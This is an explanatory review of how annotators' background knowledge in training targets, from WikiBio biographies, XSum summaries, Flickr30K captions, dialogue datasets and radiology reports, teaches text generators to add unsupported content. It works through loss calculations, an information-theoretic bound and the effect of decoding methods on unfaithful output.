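# Annotators' background knowledge in training texts and the faithfulness of text generators

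## What it means for a training text to say more than its input

A conditional text generator is a model that produces text from given material, such as a news article to summarize, a table of facts to put into a sentence, a chest X-ray to report on, or a question with a few documents. It learns from pairs of an input, which is everything the model receives when it writes, and a target, which is the text it is trained to produce for that input. When researchers use such a text to score a model's output rather than to train the model, they call it a reference.

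The annotator who wrote the target text often knew more than the input contains, and some of that extra knowledge went into the text. Training then pushes the model towards unsupported content, which a reader cannot infer from the input, whether or not it is true. For many uses this is serious. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary of a patient's information form, where invented content could put the patient at risk.

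### Learning one token at a time

Text generators work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given an input *x* and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole target *y* of *T* tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, taken in order:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

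During training the model does not write freely. At each position it receives the input and the annotator's own words up to that point, and the training program reads off the probability that the model gives to the annotator's next token. That probability is the model's confidence in the token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence, which the program sums or averages over the target:

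$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In natural logarithms, a token with confidence 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a token with confidence 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. After each batch of pairs, the program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. The annotator's tokens become more probable and, since the probabilities must sum to 1, other tokens become less so. Most current generators are trained this way twice, first on a very large body of general text (pretraining) and then on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). In use, the finished model has no annotator's text to follow, so it chooses a token, adds it to its own text and continues from there.

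The formula has no term for truth or for whether the input supports a token. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) conceded in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* that the loss in their early neural generator treated a wrong nationality or occupation as no worse than a wrong determiner, such as "a" for "the".

### The drummer of Silkworm

WikiBio, the dataset that Lebret and colleagues built for that generator, shows the problem. It contains 728,321 biographies from the English Wikipedia of September 2015. The input is the infobox, the table of facts that accompanies an article, and the target is the article's first sentence, which was not written from the table. The average table has 53.1 tokens and the average sentence 26.1, of which only 9.5 also occur in the table. Much of the rest, but not all, is grammar, punctuation and paraphrase.

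*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) uses an entry on the American musician Michael Dahlquist as its opening example. His infobox gives his name, his birth in Seattle on December 22, 1965, his death in Skokie, Illinois, on July 14, 2005, his occupation (drummer) and his instrument (drums). The target gives his name and the two dates, then adds that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". Everything up to "drummer" follows from the table, but the band does not. The table lists Seattle only as his birthplace, and people do not always play in bands from the town where they were born.

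The sentence is true, since Dahlquist was Silkworm's drummer. But Dhingra and colleagues observe that no system can be expected to produce the extra information from the table alone. They call such references divergent, and they found extra information in well over half of the WikiBio references they checked.

A current language model, whose pretraining text probably includes Dahlquist's Wikipedia article, might well supply the right band. The training pair would still be unsound, because the name would come from the model's parameters and not from the table. The same model would have nothing to draw on for a drummer whom hardly anyone has written about.

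### Faithful and factual

An output is faithful if it contains only what its input supports, and factual if it is true of the world. It can have either property without the other.

| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | From Dahlquist's table: he was a drummer | From a document that wrongly places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town: they took place in Cape Town |
| **Unfaithful** | From Dahlquist's table: he was a drummer in Silkworm | From Dahlquist's table: he was a drummer in the Grateful Dead |

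An output can be both faithful and false only if its input is wrong. The Olympic case comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models. A user supplies a document that gives the wrong location for the games and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is the true location but not the one in the document.

Researchers disagree most about outputs that are true but unfaithful. Dhingra and colleagues told their human raters to count any addition against a sentence, even a true and valuable one. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and still factual, though they acknowledge that the field has reached no consensus. According to Ji and colleagues, tolerance for unfaithful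 output is very low in summarization and in generation from tables, but higher in open-ended dialogue, where a system should also be engaging.

A practical argument for the strict view is that a reader who has only Dahlquist's table cannot tell the true addition from the false one, because the table mentions neither Silkworm nor the Grateful Dead. When Maynez and colleagues had people check the summaries of several neural systems, over 90% of the additions were erroneous. But a year later, in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) concluded that much of what state-of-the-art summarizers add is consistent with world knowledge and can give useful background. The proportion of false additions presumably depends on the system and on how one counts.

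Factuality is also harder to establish than it looks. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, illustrate the true-but-unfaithful case with a record of a 45-year-old man who has pneumonia and receives antibiotics. They class an output that says he receives amoxicillin as factual because amoxicillin is commonly prescribed for pneumonia. The record is enough to judge the output's faithfulness, but not its factuality, because it doesn't show whether this man took amoxicillin.

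### Contradicting the input and going beyond it

Unfaithful content either contradicts the source or adds a claim that the source neither confirms nor excludes. The survey by Ji and colleagues has an example of each. Its source text dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and a summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts it. The same text mentions clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine but not China, so a summary stating that China has begun such trials adds a claim.

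Targets can contradict their input as well as add to it. The WikiBio sentence about Frederick Parker-Rhodes, an English linguist and mycologist, gives his birth month as March, while his infobox gives November. Lebret and colleagues suspected that a contributor had edited one and not the other. An annotator's background knowledge typically produces additions, like the name of the band, rather than contradictions.

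The literature often uses "intrinsic" for contradictions and "extrinsic" for additions, but not consistently. Maynez and colleagues count as intrinsic anything that misrepresents material from the document. One of their examples is a summary containing the phrase "President Obama", where the article mentions both Obama and the presidency without connecting them. The summary may infer too much, but it hardly contradicts the article. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, so they no longer compare the output with the input document.

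The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, to its current broad use for fluent statements that are factually wrong. They imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarization might call that a hallucination, but one in open-domain question answering might not. The older sense is more useful for studying what annotators add, so hallucination here means content in a model's output that is unsupported or contradicted by the source text, unless a study defines it otherwise.

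All of this presupposes a line between what an input supports and what it does not, and the line is blurred. One text entails another when a reader can infer the second from the first. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, build their definitions on this relation. Take a document *D*, a body of outside world knowledge *E* and a sentence *s*:

- *D* entails *s*: the document supports the sentence.
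- *D* entails the negation of *s*: the sentence contradicts the document.
- *D* alone does not entail *s*, but *D* and *E* together do: the sentence is "out-dependent".
- *D* does not entail the negation of *s*, and even *D* and *E* together do not entail *s*: the sentence is fabricated.

Under this scheme, Silkworm would count as out-dependent and the Grateful Dead as fabricated. In a less clear-cut case from the same work, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf will read this as a paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters wears a green jacket, but others would have to look it up. Averaged over models, about 9% of the sentences that Ding and colleagues examined were out-dependent. Even a model as strong as GPT-5 produced outright hallucinations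 in roughly 6% of sentences.

Tables raise the same difficulty. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, notes that a table listing Paris as someone's birthplace suggests the person is French, though exceptions are conceivable, and that human raters tended to label such inferences "mostly faithful". Any count of unsupported content therefore depends partly on how much common knowledge the person counting allows as support.

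### The people who write the targets

Some annotators are paid to label data. But *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) points out that many collections of text arose naturally and were not created to train models. The people who wrote those texts also count as annotators here, because the training loss is computed the same way on their words as on a paid worker's.

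Journalists are one such group. XSum, a much-studied summarization dataset, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, each of which is the journalist's own introductory sentence to the article. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The year of the election, 2016, appears only in the introduction, because the journalist knew it and had no reason to repeat it.

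Similarly, Wikipedia editors write an opening sentence to tell readers who someone was, and no one asks them to include only facts from the infobox.

Doctors' extra knowledge often comes from an earlier examination. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) explains that an X-ray and its report capture one moment in a longer course of care. Radiologists therefore often refer to previous studies, writing that a finding is "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes these comparisons as clinically appropriate for a radiologist who has the earlier images. A model trained on the reports without those images still learns to reproduce the comparisons.

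These additions are usually good practice in the setting where the text was written. A summary reflects what its author knows, and Maynez and colleagues remark that an engaging sports report depends on an understanding of the game. A radiologist who ignored last month's scan would be doing the job badly. The problem arises later, when the builder of a dataset pairs the text with an input that lacks information the writer had.

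### From extra knowledge to learned behaviour

The argument against such pairs is that they teach a model to add facts its input doesn't support. An annotator knows something that the input lacks and writes it into the target. The model has no basis for predicting those words, so it gives them low probability and the loss is high. Training reduces the loss by changing the parameters. Nothing in the table points to Silkworm, but from thousands of biographies the model can instead learn that sentences about drummers tend to continue with the name of a band. When it is later used, it supplies a band for a drummer whose table has none.

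Two terms from the wider study of datasets apply here. An annotation artifact is a regularity that comes from how people wrote or labelled the data rather than from the task itself. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data that a model can exploit but does not hold for the task in general.

Human raters can count unsupported content in targets, and researchers can measure a model's confidence and loss directly, token by token. It is harder to show that the unsupported words cause the model's later behaviour. Ji and colleagues write that divergence between source and target can encourage ungrounded text. Filippova goes further and regards imperfect training data as the primary cause of unfaithful output.

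However, the same survey cites work by Parikh and colleagues in which models still hallucinated when the training texts diverged very little from their inputs. It also lists causes unrelated to annotators. A model generates each token from its own earlier ones, so one error can lead to another; random sampling adds unexpected words; and large pretrained models may rely more on what is stored in their parameters than on the input. Even if annotators' background knowledge does lead to unfaithful output, it may explain only part of it. To find out how large that part is, researchers have to change the target texts while keeping the model and training procedure fixed, then see whether the outputs change.

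## How annotators' outside knowledge enters the data, and how often

Unsupported content gets into training data when paid workers guess at what a photograph does not show, when people in recorded conversations offer opinions and ignore the article on the screen, and when radiologists, journalists and Wikipedia editors draw on what they know from their own work. Researchers have had people check samples from several widely used datasets, and in most of the samples, well over half of the texts contained something that the input did not support.

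### What people add to a picture

Builders of image-description collections tried to keep outside knowledge out. Flickr30K, a standard dataset for training systems that describe images, consists of 31,783 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, each with five one-sentence descriptions. Young, Lai and colleagues introduced it in *From image descriptions to visual denotations* (2014). As annotators, they chose people "not familiar with the specific entities and circumstances" in the photographs. They wanted sentences such as "Three people setting up a tent". People who caption their own photographs tend to write sentences more like "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", which names a place and an occasion that a stranger cannot tell from the picture.

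The practice is older than this wording. Young and colleagues took their guidelines from Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier's *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (2013). For that paper, Hodosh and colleagues collected descriptions of about 8,000 of the photographs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave the workers no context for the pictures and concluded that the resulting descriptions "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone".

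*Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, an earlier paper by Rashtchian, Young and colleagues (2010), describes that collection in detail. In a first round, on 1,000 other images, some workers speculated or made jokes. One wrote that a dog was "not very happy" next to a dumpster, and another that a goat was ready for a haircut. Many more wrote poor English. For the next round, Rashtchian and colleagues introduced an entrance test with thirty questions on spelling and grammar and ten on choosing the better of two descriptions. Three experts then accepted over 97% of a sample of 600 sentences. However, they were judging the English, as paid checkers had in an earlier attempt at filtering, and did not see the pictures, so their check could catch misspellings but not guesses.

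The rule also excludes only knowledge of the particular scene. A stranger to the scene cannot name the Olympic Peninsula but still has expectations about how offices, families and sports halls work. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, calls it an untested assumption that the descriptions are based only on the images. His main example is a photograph of a blond woman and a bald man who stand indoors and look at each other, the man with his arms crossed. One of the five annotators described only what was visible. The other four described the pair as a worker and her boss, a manager and an employee discussing job performance, a woman being criticized by her boss, and "Sonic employees talking about work".

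Van Miltenburg uses the term "unwarranted inferences" for such additions, which are statements about the people or things in an image that go beyond what can be learned from the image alone. He found workers guessing at activities, ethnicity, events, goals, relationships and occupations. They called dark-skinned people African-American wherever the photograph was taken. They wrote that people sitting in a gym were "watching a game", though it could have been any kind of event, and that a man was fastening a climbing harness "in order to have some fun". They described older people near children as the children's parents, and a man in a workshop as a graphics designer.

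Annotators' expectations can also affect descriptions that add nothing to the image. Among the 697 Flickr30K images whose descriptions contain the word "baby", Van Miltenburg counted 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 black babies. Workers mentioned a white baby's colour in fewer than 1% of cases, and an Asian or black baby's ethnicity much more often. He treats this as linguistic bias, which concerns the features people choose to mention, rather than as unwarranted inference. The distinction matters for faithfulness because a model can learn a skewed habit of description even when the images support every word of its training texts.

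Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, tested whether the inferences were peculiar to American crowd workers. They had 72 Dutch workers write 10,070 descriptions of 2,014 Flickr30K images, then compared Dutch, German and English descriptions of the same 1,014 photographs, with 5,070 sentences in each language. Unwarranted inferences appeared throughout the Dutch and German data too. Workers often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother, and people writing in all three languages suggested that an older woman in one photograph was the grandmother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

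The same comparison shows how much a description depends on what its writer knows. All five Dutch workers and two of the Germans recognized the back of a street organ in a photograph of a Dutch shopping street, while English-language workers described it as a "yellow truck" or a "strange looking wood trailer". Three Dutch workers placed another photograph in Paris or mentioned the Arc de Triomphe, and one of them correctly named the Tuileries garden. No German or American worker identified the place, and one American thought it was the Washington Monument. Two Americans, but no Europeans, recognized a Denver Broncos jersey.

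The organ, the arch and the jersey are visible, and a model that has seen enough of them can learn to name them from the pixels. "Grandmother" lacks this kind of support, because no number of photographs will show whether a particular older woman is related to the child beside her. Whether a description goes beyond an image therefore depends on who is looking, much as the green jacket of the Masters Tournament supports a claim only for readers who know about golf.

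Neither of van Miltenburg's studies was designed to measure how common the inferences are across a whole dataset. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) finds that annotators of COCO, another large collection, also made unwarranted inferences, in this case about gender. The best source for an overall rate is a smaller dataset about faces.

For *Face2Text*, Gatt, Tanti and colleagues (2018) collected 1,400 descriptions of 400 close-up photographs of public figures from 185 unpaid volunteers. They gave few instructions because they wanted variety, but asked the volunteers not to name anyone they recognized. For one photograph of a serious-looking man with a moustache, one volunteer wrote only "criminal", another described a man "struggling with an administrative problem", and a third described a man dedicated to his work.

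Eight members of the research team then answered yes-or-no questions about 194 descriptions each. They judged that 46% contained elements "inferred but external to the image". All eight rated 20 descriptions in common so that Gatt and colleagues could calculate Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Kappa was only 0.48 for this question, compared with at least 0.71 for the others. Some annotators treated a person's age as a physical feature and others as an inference. The loose instructions probably also raised the rate, so 46% is not an estimate for Flickr30K, whose workers had a narrower task.

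### Conversation partners with opinions of their own

In a knowledge-grounded dialogue dataset, people chat while viewing text relevant to the current turn. A model trained on the conversations is meant to learn to talk about whatever text it receives. But people who chat for a small payment have little reason to stick to the text, and talking about themselves is often easier or more natural.

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited three such datasets: Wizard of Wikipedia, TopicalChat, and CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films. Two linguists judged random samples of 200 responses from the training data. They labelled a response entailed if the text on the screen fully supported it, and partially hallucinated if it mixed supported and unsupported material. They labelled it hallucinated if it could not be verified from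 the text, even if it was true. Two smaller categories covered vague replies, such as "Sounds good", and "uncooperative" replies, which the text supported but which did not fit the conversation.

In CMU-DoG, 61.4% of responses were purely hallucinated, 5.1% were partially hallucinated, mixing supported and unsupported content, and 16.2% were fully entailed. TopicalChat was similar, with 46.8% pure hallucination, 17.1% partial hallucination and 22.9% entailment. Wizard of Wikipedia had nearly as many responses with some hallucination, but most of these were partial. Its responses were 19.7% purely hallucinated, 42.3% partially hallucinated and 24.1% fully entailed. The linguists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia and nearly as high on the other two datasets.

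The amount of text on the screen does not obviously explain the differences. Wizard of Wikipedia had slightly the least hallucination, even though it showed people the least text, an average of 27 words compared with 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat. This suggests that having too little material was not the only reason people went beyond the text.

Dziri and colleagues also classified the responses by speech act and found that most of the hallucinations were disclosures of opinions, feelings or personal experience: 50.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. The rest included objective statements, true or false, that the text did not support, as well as irrelevant questions and acknowledgements of unsupported claims. A speaker's liking for a film counts as outside information because nothing in the model's input reveals it, but it is not a fact recalled from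 memory. The share of responses that contain such facts must therefore be a good deal smaller than the three-fifths that contain hallucinations.

### Doctors who know the patient

According to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, radiologists routinely use four kinds of information that most systems for generating reports have left out: earlier scans, additional views of the chest, the reason for the examination, and the technique and its limitations.

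One report in its data concerns a man with cirrhosis who had undergone a procedure to drain fluid from around his right lung. The radiologist found air around that lung and described it as "new from prior exam", but a single image cannot show that the air is new. In another example, the entire conclusion is that an opacity at the base of the left lung has worsened and that the blood vessels of the lungs look slightly better. Both findings are comparisons with an earlier image, and without it a model might at best describe the opacity and the vessels as they are now.

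The work describes such phrases as frequent in the reference reports but gives no count. Any count would depend on the mix of patients, because some have a long series of earlier studies in the data and others have none for the radiologist to compare.

Dataset builders sometimes widen the gap between what the annotator knew and what the model is given. MIMIC-CXR, one of the main public collections, has 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 examinations, which means many examinations produced more than one image. *VividMed* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) followed earlier work in giving its model only frontal images as the basis for a report, because these show the anatomy most clearly. The radiologist who wrote the report may have had a side view as well. Luo and colleagues recognized that the texts could encourage hallucination, and they addressed what they call "hallucination vulnerability"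 in the MIMIC-CXR reports, in reports on three-dimensional chest scans and in the captions of a mixed collection of radiographs.

Datasets built from older texts can inherit their unsupported phrases. The 2025 work on clinical context uses reports from MIMIC-CXR and a second archive, CheXpert Plus, taken from a recent dataset in which GPT-4 parsed the free-form text into a standard structure. The resulting training sets contain 181,874 examples for the detailed findings and 405,972 for the conclusions, and the structured reports still include "new from prior exam". Such phrases, which rely on the radiologist's knowledge of earlier studies, remain unsupported unless someone deliberately removes them or, as this project does, adds those studies to the input.

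Hospital doctors are in a similar position when they summarize a patient's stay. They may have spoken to the patient, the family and colleagues, and those conversations may not appear in the notes that a dataset supplies as input.

### Texts that existed before their inputs

The writers discussed so far had the input, or something close to it, in front of them. In many large datasets the writers did not, because the builder took an existing text and an accompanying document or table and assumed that one could serve as a description of the other.

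WikiBio, the source of the Silkworm example, is of this type. Dhingra and colleagues showed crowd workers its infobox tables and reference sentences and asked whether each reference mentioned only what one could infer from its table. Three workers judged each pair, and by majority vote 62% of the references contained extra information. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.30, and Dhingra and colleagues noticed that workers sometimes disagreed about what a table reasonably implies.

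In a separate test on 1,100 tables, about 500 workers compared pairs of sentences and chose the better summary of each table, applying the strict rule against additions. They ranked the human references, the kind of text the model was trained on, below the output of the best neural system.

News summaries can also contain information that isn't in the source. XSum uses journalists' introductory sentences as summaries of their articles. Maynez and colleagues asked three annotators per item to mark unsupported content in 500 of these summaries, and the annotators found some in 76.9%. RotoWire, a dataset of basketball reports, pairs each report with the statistics of the game. A sportswriter may mention an injury from the previous week or the team's next opponent, neither of which is in the statistics.

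Photo captions show most clearly why people write this way. The SBU Captioned Photo Dataset contains a million Flickr images with their owners' captions. Its builders threw out the vast majority of the images they collected because the captions were not descriptive. Even so, Hodosh and colleagues found that 67 of 100 randomly chosen captions from the final dataset gave information that no one could get from the image. One says that the photographer's condo building is in the background and that the party is on its way to a shop in Chicago.

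Hodosh and colleagues attribute the unsupported content in found captions to the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which hold that people try to say what is relevant and to say neither too little nor too much. The reader of a caption can see the photograph, so a cooperative writer supplies what it leaves out. If that is right, even careful writers would include such content.

Texts match the data more closely when annotators write them from that data. For the WebNLG dataset, people were given a few facts, such as a person's birthplace, and wrote a text to express them. Dhingra and colleagues consider these reference texts less likely to diverge from the input and found that they cover far more of it than WikiBio's do, often all of it. But annotators who write from the input can still add information that isn't in it, as the picture descriptions show.

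### Other flaws in the same data

Target texts can also leave out information they should include, a problem that does not come from the writer's knowledge. Judged by word overlap, the average WikiBio reference covers only about 40% of its table, and references that add nothing beyond the table tend to omit much of it. Omissions may teach a model to be brief or selective, but they do not train it to produce unsupported words.

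Some texts barely relate to their input. In the SBU sample, a further 23 captions described only a small detail or were just commentary, such as one in the voice of a dog that promises not to chew the couch. Gatt and colleagues asked about irrelevant descriptions in a separate question and classed 13% as garbage. The 46% excludes any description that even one annotator put in that class.

Annotators also make plain mistakes. In the cross-linguistic study, for each of seven photographs of American football, at least one Dutch worker wrote that the game was rugby. For each of the three rugby matches, at least one American worker called the game soccer or football. These errors came from too little knowledge rather than too much, and the resulting descriptions contradict the pictures.

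In practice, these categories are hard to tell apart. A guess based on general knowledge can be wrong, so an unwarranted inference may look like a mistake. More importantly, people who audit a dataset can see that a phrase lacks support, but they usually can't tell whether the writer knew it, guessed it, invented it or was thinking of something else. Most published rates therefore include unsupported content of every origin, and the share due to real background knowledge must be lower by an unknown amount.

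### The rates side by side

| Dataset | Texts counted | Rate | Sample | Judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face2Text | Face descriptions with inferred elements | 46% | 194 per judge | Eight members of the research team | Gatt and colleagues |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Responses wholly or partly unsupported | 62.0% | 200 | Two linguists | Dziri and colleagues |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | The same | 74.4% | 4,000 | Four crowd workers | Dziri and colleagues |
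| TopicalChat | The same | 63.9% | 200 | Two linguists | Dziri and colleagues |
| CMU-DoG | The same | 66.5% | 200 | Two linguists | Dziri and colleagues |
| WikiBio | Opening sentences with extra information | 62% | 1,100 | Three crowd workers per sentence | Dhingra and colleagues |
| SBU | Photo captions with information not in the image | 67% | 100 | Not specified | Hodosh and colleagues |
| XSum | Summary sentences with unsupported content | 76.9% | 500 | Three annotators per sentence | Maynez and colleagues |

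The figures do not reliably rank the datasets from worst (XSum) to best (Face2Text). The two rows for Wizard of Wikipedia describe the same dataset under the same definitions, yet they differ by twelve percentage points. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, so chance alone does not easily account for the gap. Dziri and colleagues reasonably take the larger sample as confirmation that the problem is widespread, but the crowd workers were probably also stricter than the linguists.

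Standards differ more across datasets. A dialogue response counts as unsupported if it contains an opinion, whereas Gatt and colleagues asked about a face's emotional state and about inference in separate questions. The workers who judged WikiBio had to decide what a table reasonably implies, and they often disagreed. The samples were also selected differently, since SBU had already been heavily filtered and the Face2Text figure excludes garbage entries. Comparisons within one audit are safer, such as the finding that CMU-DoG contains about three times as many purely hallucinated responses as Wizard of Wikipedia.

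These counts date from 2013 to 2022 and cover datasets that shaped much research on text generation. They do not measure the proportion of unsupported content in the much larger collections of captions and instructions used to train current models.

The 62% is a share of whole texts, so it doesn't measure how much of each text lacks support. It includes targets like the Silkworm sentence, where only one phrase of a few tokens is unsupported, as well as remarks about the speaker's favourite film, which may have no supported word in them.

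## Why unsupported words get low confidence and high loss, and what the model learns from them

A model given only Michael Dahlquist's table must spread its probability over many band names, so Silkworm gets little of it. Information theory sets a lower limit on the loss in such cases and helps explain what the model learns from the sentence when it cannot learn the fact.

### The price of hidden knowledge

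Let *X* be the input, *Y* the target and *K* whatever the annotator knew beyond the input. For any one input, annotators could write many different targets, some more likely than others. Write *p* for these true probabilities and *q* for the probabilities that the model assigns. The model's expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid X)] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\big)\big]$$

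The first term on the right, the conditional entropy *H(Y|X)*, is the expected loss of an ideal model whose probabilities match the annotators'. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual model is from that ideal. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Training can shrink the second term but has no effect on the first, so *H(Y|X)* is the lowest expected loss for any model that sees only *X*.

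This minimum has two parts:

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X, K) + I(Y; K \mid X)$$

*H(Y|X,K)* is the uncertainty that would remain if the model had the annotator's knowledge as well as the input. It is rarely zero, because two people who know the same things still choose different words and mention different facts. *I(Y;K|X)* is the conditional mutual information between the text and the hidden knowledge. It is the amount by which the lowest expected loss would fall if the model also received *K*. It is zero if the hidden knowledge did not affect the text, or if whatever did affect it can already be inferred from the input, and positive otherwise.

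The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for a model of any design or size. More training on the same inputs cannot remove the loss from unsupported words either, unless the model memorises individual pairs. A model with enough parameters can do this by linking some peculiarity of each input to the words its annotator happened to write. The loss then falls below the limit on those pairs but not on new ones.

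### Headlines with a weekday

Suppose that a model learns to write headlines from news articles. In 60% of the targets, the annotator ends the headline with "on" and a weekday, and in the other 40% the headline stops just before that point. The five working days are equally likely, and the articles never reveal the day. A model that has learned these proportions exactly has the following confidence and loss at the end of a headline:

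| Token in the target | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "on" | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| The day, after "on" | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| End of headline, with no day | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The average loss for this part of the headline is 0.6 × (0.51 + 1.61) + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 1.64. If the input also stated the day, the model could predict the day with certainty, but not whether this annotator would mention it. The average loss would then be 0.67, which is *H(Y|X,K)* in this example. The remaining 0.97 is *I(Y;K|X)*, the extra loss from not knowing the day.

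Training never makes the model confident about the day. When a target contains "Thursday", the training program raises the model's score for Thursday and lowers its scores for the other four days. When the next target contains "Monday", the program raises Monday's score and lowers Thursday's. Once each day has a probability of 0.2, these adjustments cancel out on average, but the loss on each day remains high. The probability of "on" settles at 0.6 in the same way, which is enough to make it the most likely next token.

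The loss discourages the model from leaving the day out, even though the model can't get it right. If the model gave "on" a probability of only 0.01, its loss would be 4.6 in six headlines out of ten, and the average loss at that position would rise from 0.67 to 2.77. More generally, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) point out in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that the loss has no upper limit, so a model that gives zero probability to even one reference text has an infinite loss overall. The model therefore has to reserve some probability for every kind of text that annotators write, including the kinds that its input cannot justify.

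Memorising raises the loss on new articles. A model might learn to associate an incidental feature of the training articles with particular days, and so give a probability of 0.96 to one day and 0.01 to each of the others. If the feature has no real connection with the day, the expected loss on the day rises from 1.61 to about 3.7. Fine-tuning language models on facts that are new to them raises a similar concern.

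The model can learn from these targets how often annotators add a day, where in the headline they put it and what kind of word it is, but not which day is correct.

### From probabilities to text

Whether the model adds an unsupported day depends on decoding, the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so the model adds a day as often as the annotators did, in 60% of headlines. Four in five of these guesses are wrong, so 48% of all headlines name the wrong day. Another 12% name the right day by luck, which makes them factual but still unfaithful.

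Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Here "on" beats stopping by 0.6 to 0.4, so the model adds a day every time and is wrong in 80% of headlines. If annotators had added a day in only 40% of the targets, greedy decoding would never add one:

| Targets with a day | Sampling: day added | Sampling: wrong day | Greedy: day added | Greedy: wrong day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 100% | 80% |
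| 40% | 40% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

A search for the most likely complete headline would leave the day out, even at the 60% rate. A headline without a day has a relative probability of 0.4, while a headline with any particular day has only 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. Beam search, a common method that keeps several partial texts and compares them as it extends them, approximates this search.

Kang and Hashimoto found a difference of this kind in a real system. They asked crowd workers how much of the information in generated headlines was also in the article. Headlines from beam search received an average rating of 3.51, and randomly sampled headlines from the same model received 2.96, with standard errors of 0.05. Headlines written by people scored 3.63.

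Greedy decoding also tends to be more faithful than sampling, though it can still lead a model to add unsupported information. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* with a text about someone who shares a home with a dog. After "I live", the word "in" is likelier than "with", but once the model has written "in" it has to name a place, and the text mentions none. Every next word then has a probability below 0.2. When they ran Flan-T5 over summaries in which people had marked the hallucinated passages, the first token of such a passage had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for other tokens. On XSum, the same model's own summaries scored 0.723 on an automatic measure of support with greedy decoding and 0.545 with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the likeliest tokens. This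 difference resembles the 40% case more than the 60% case, although random sampling also causes errors unrelated to annotators' knowledge.

A guessed day can affect the rest of the text. During training, the word "Thursday" came from an annotator who knew the day, so it was good evidence for whatever came next, such as a reference to "tomorrow's vote". When the model generates "Thursday" itself, the word carries no information about the event, but the model may still treat it as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a report on using sequence models to choose actions, calls the resulting errors delusions. They occur when a hidden factor influenced the behaviour that the model imitates, because the model then takes its own actions as evidence about the task. The report proposes treating the model's actions as interventions rather than observations, which requires a causal model. The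 problem is negligible where the observations reveal enough about the hidden factor, as they would if the article stated the weekday.

### The Gigaword headlines

Kang and Hashimoto measured the effect in Gigaword, a large dataset for generating headlines from news text. One of its headlines closely resembles the invented example. In the input, Microsoft is unveiling its first new operating system in five years, and the headline adds that businesses can get it "Thursday".

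They classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts that were not in the input, while the rest were entailed by it. A standard model for the task had an average loss of 34.3 on headlines with new facts and 20.5 on the others. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the difference of 13.8 means the model gave a typical headline with new facts about a millionth of the probability it gave a typical entailed one. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts.

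These figures are too large to be averages per token, so they must be totals for whole headlines. If headlines with new facts tend to be longer, length could explain some of the gap. Although very high losses were a fairly reliable sign of new facts, an average of 34.3 implies that many headlines with new facts had losses below 40, where they were mixed with supported ones.

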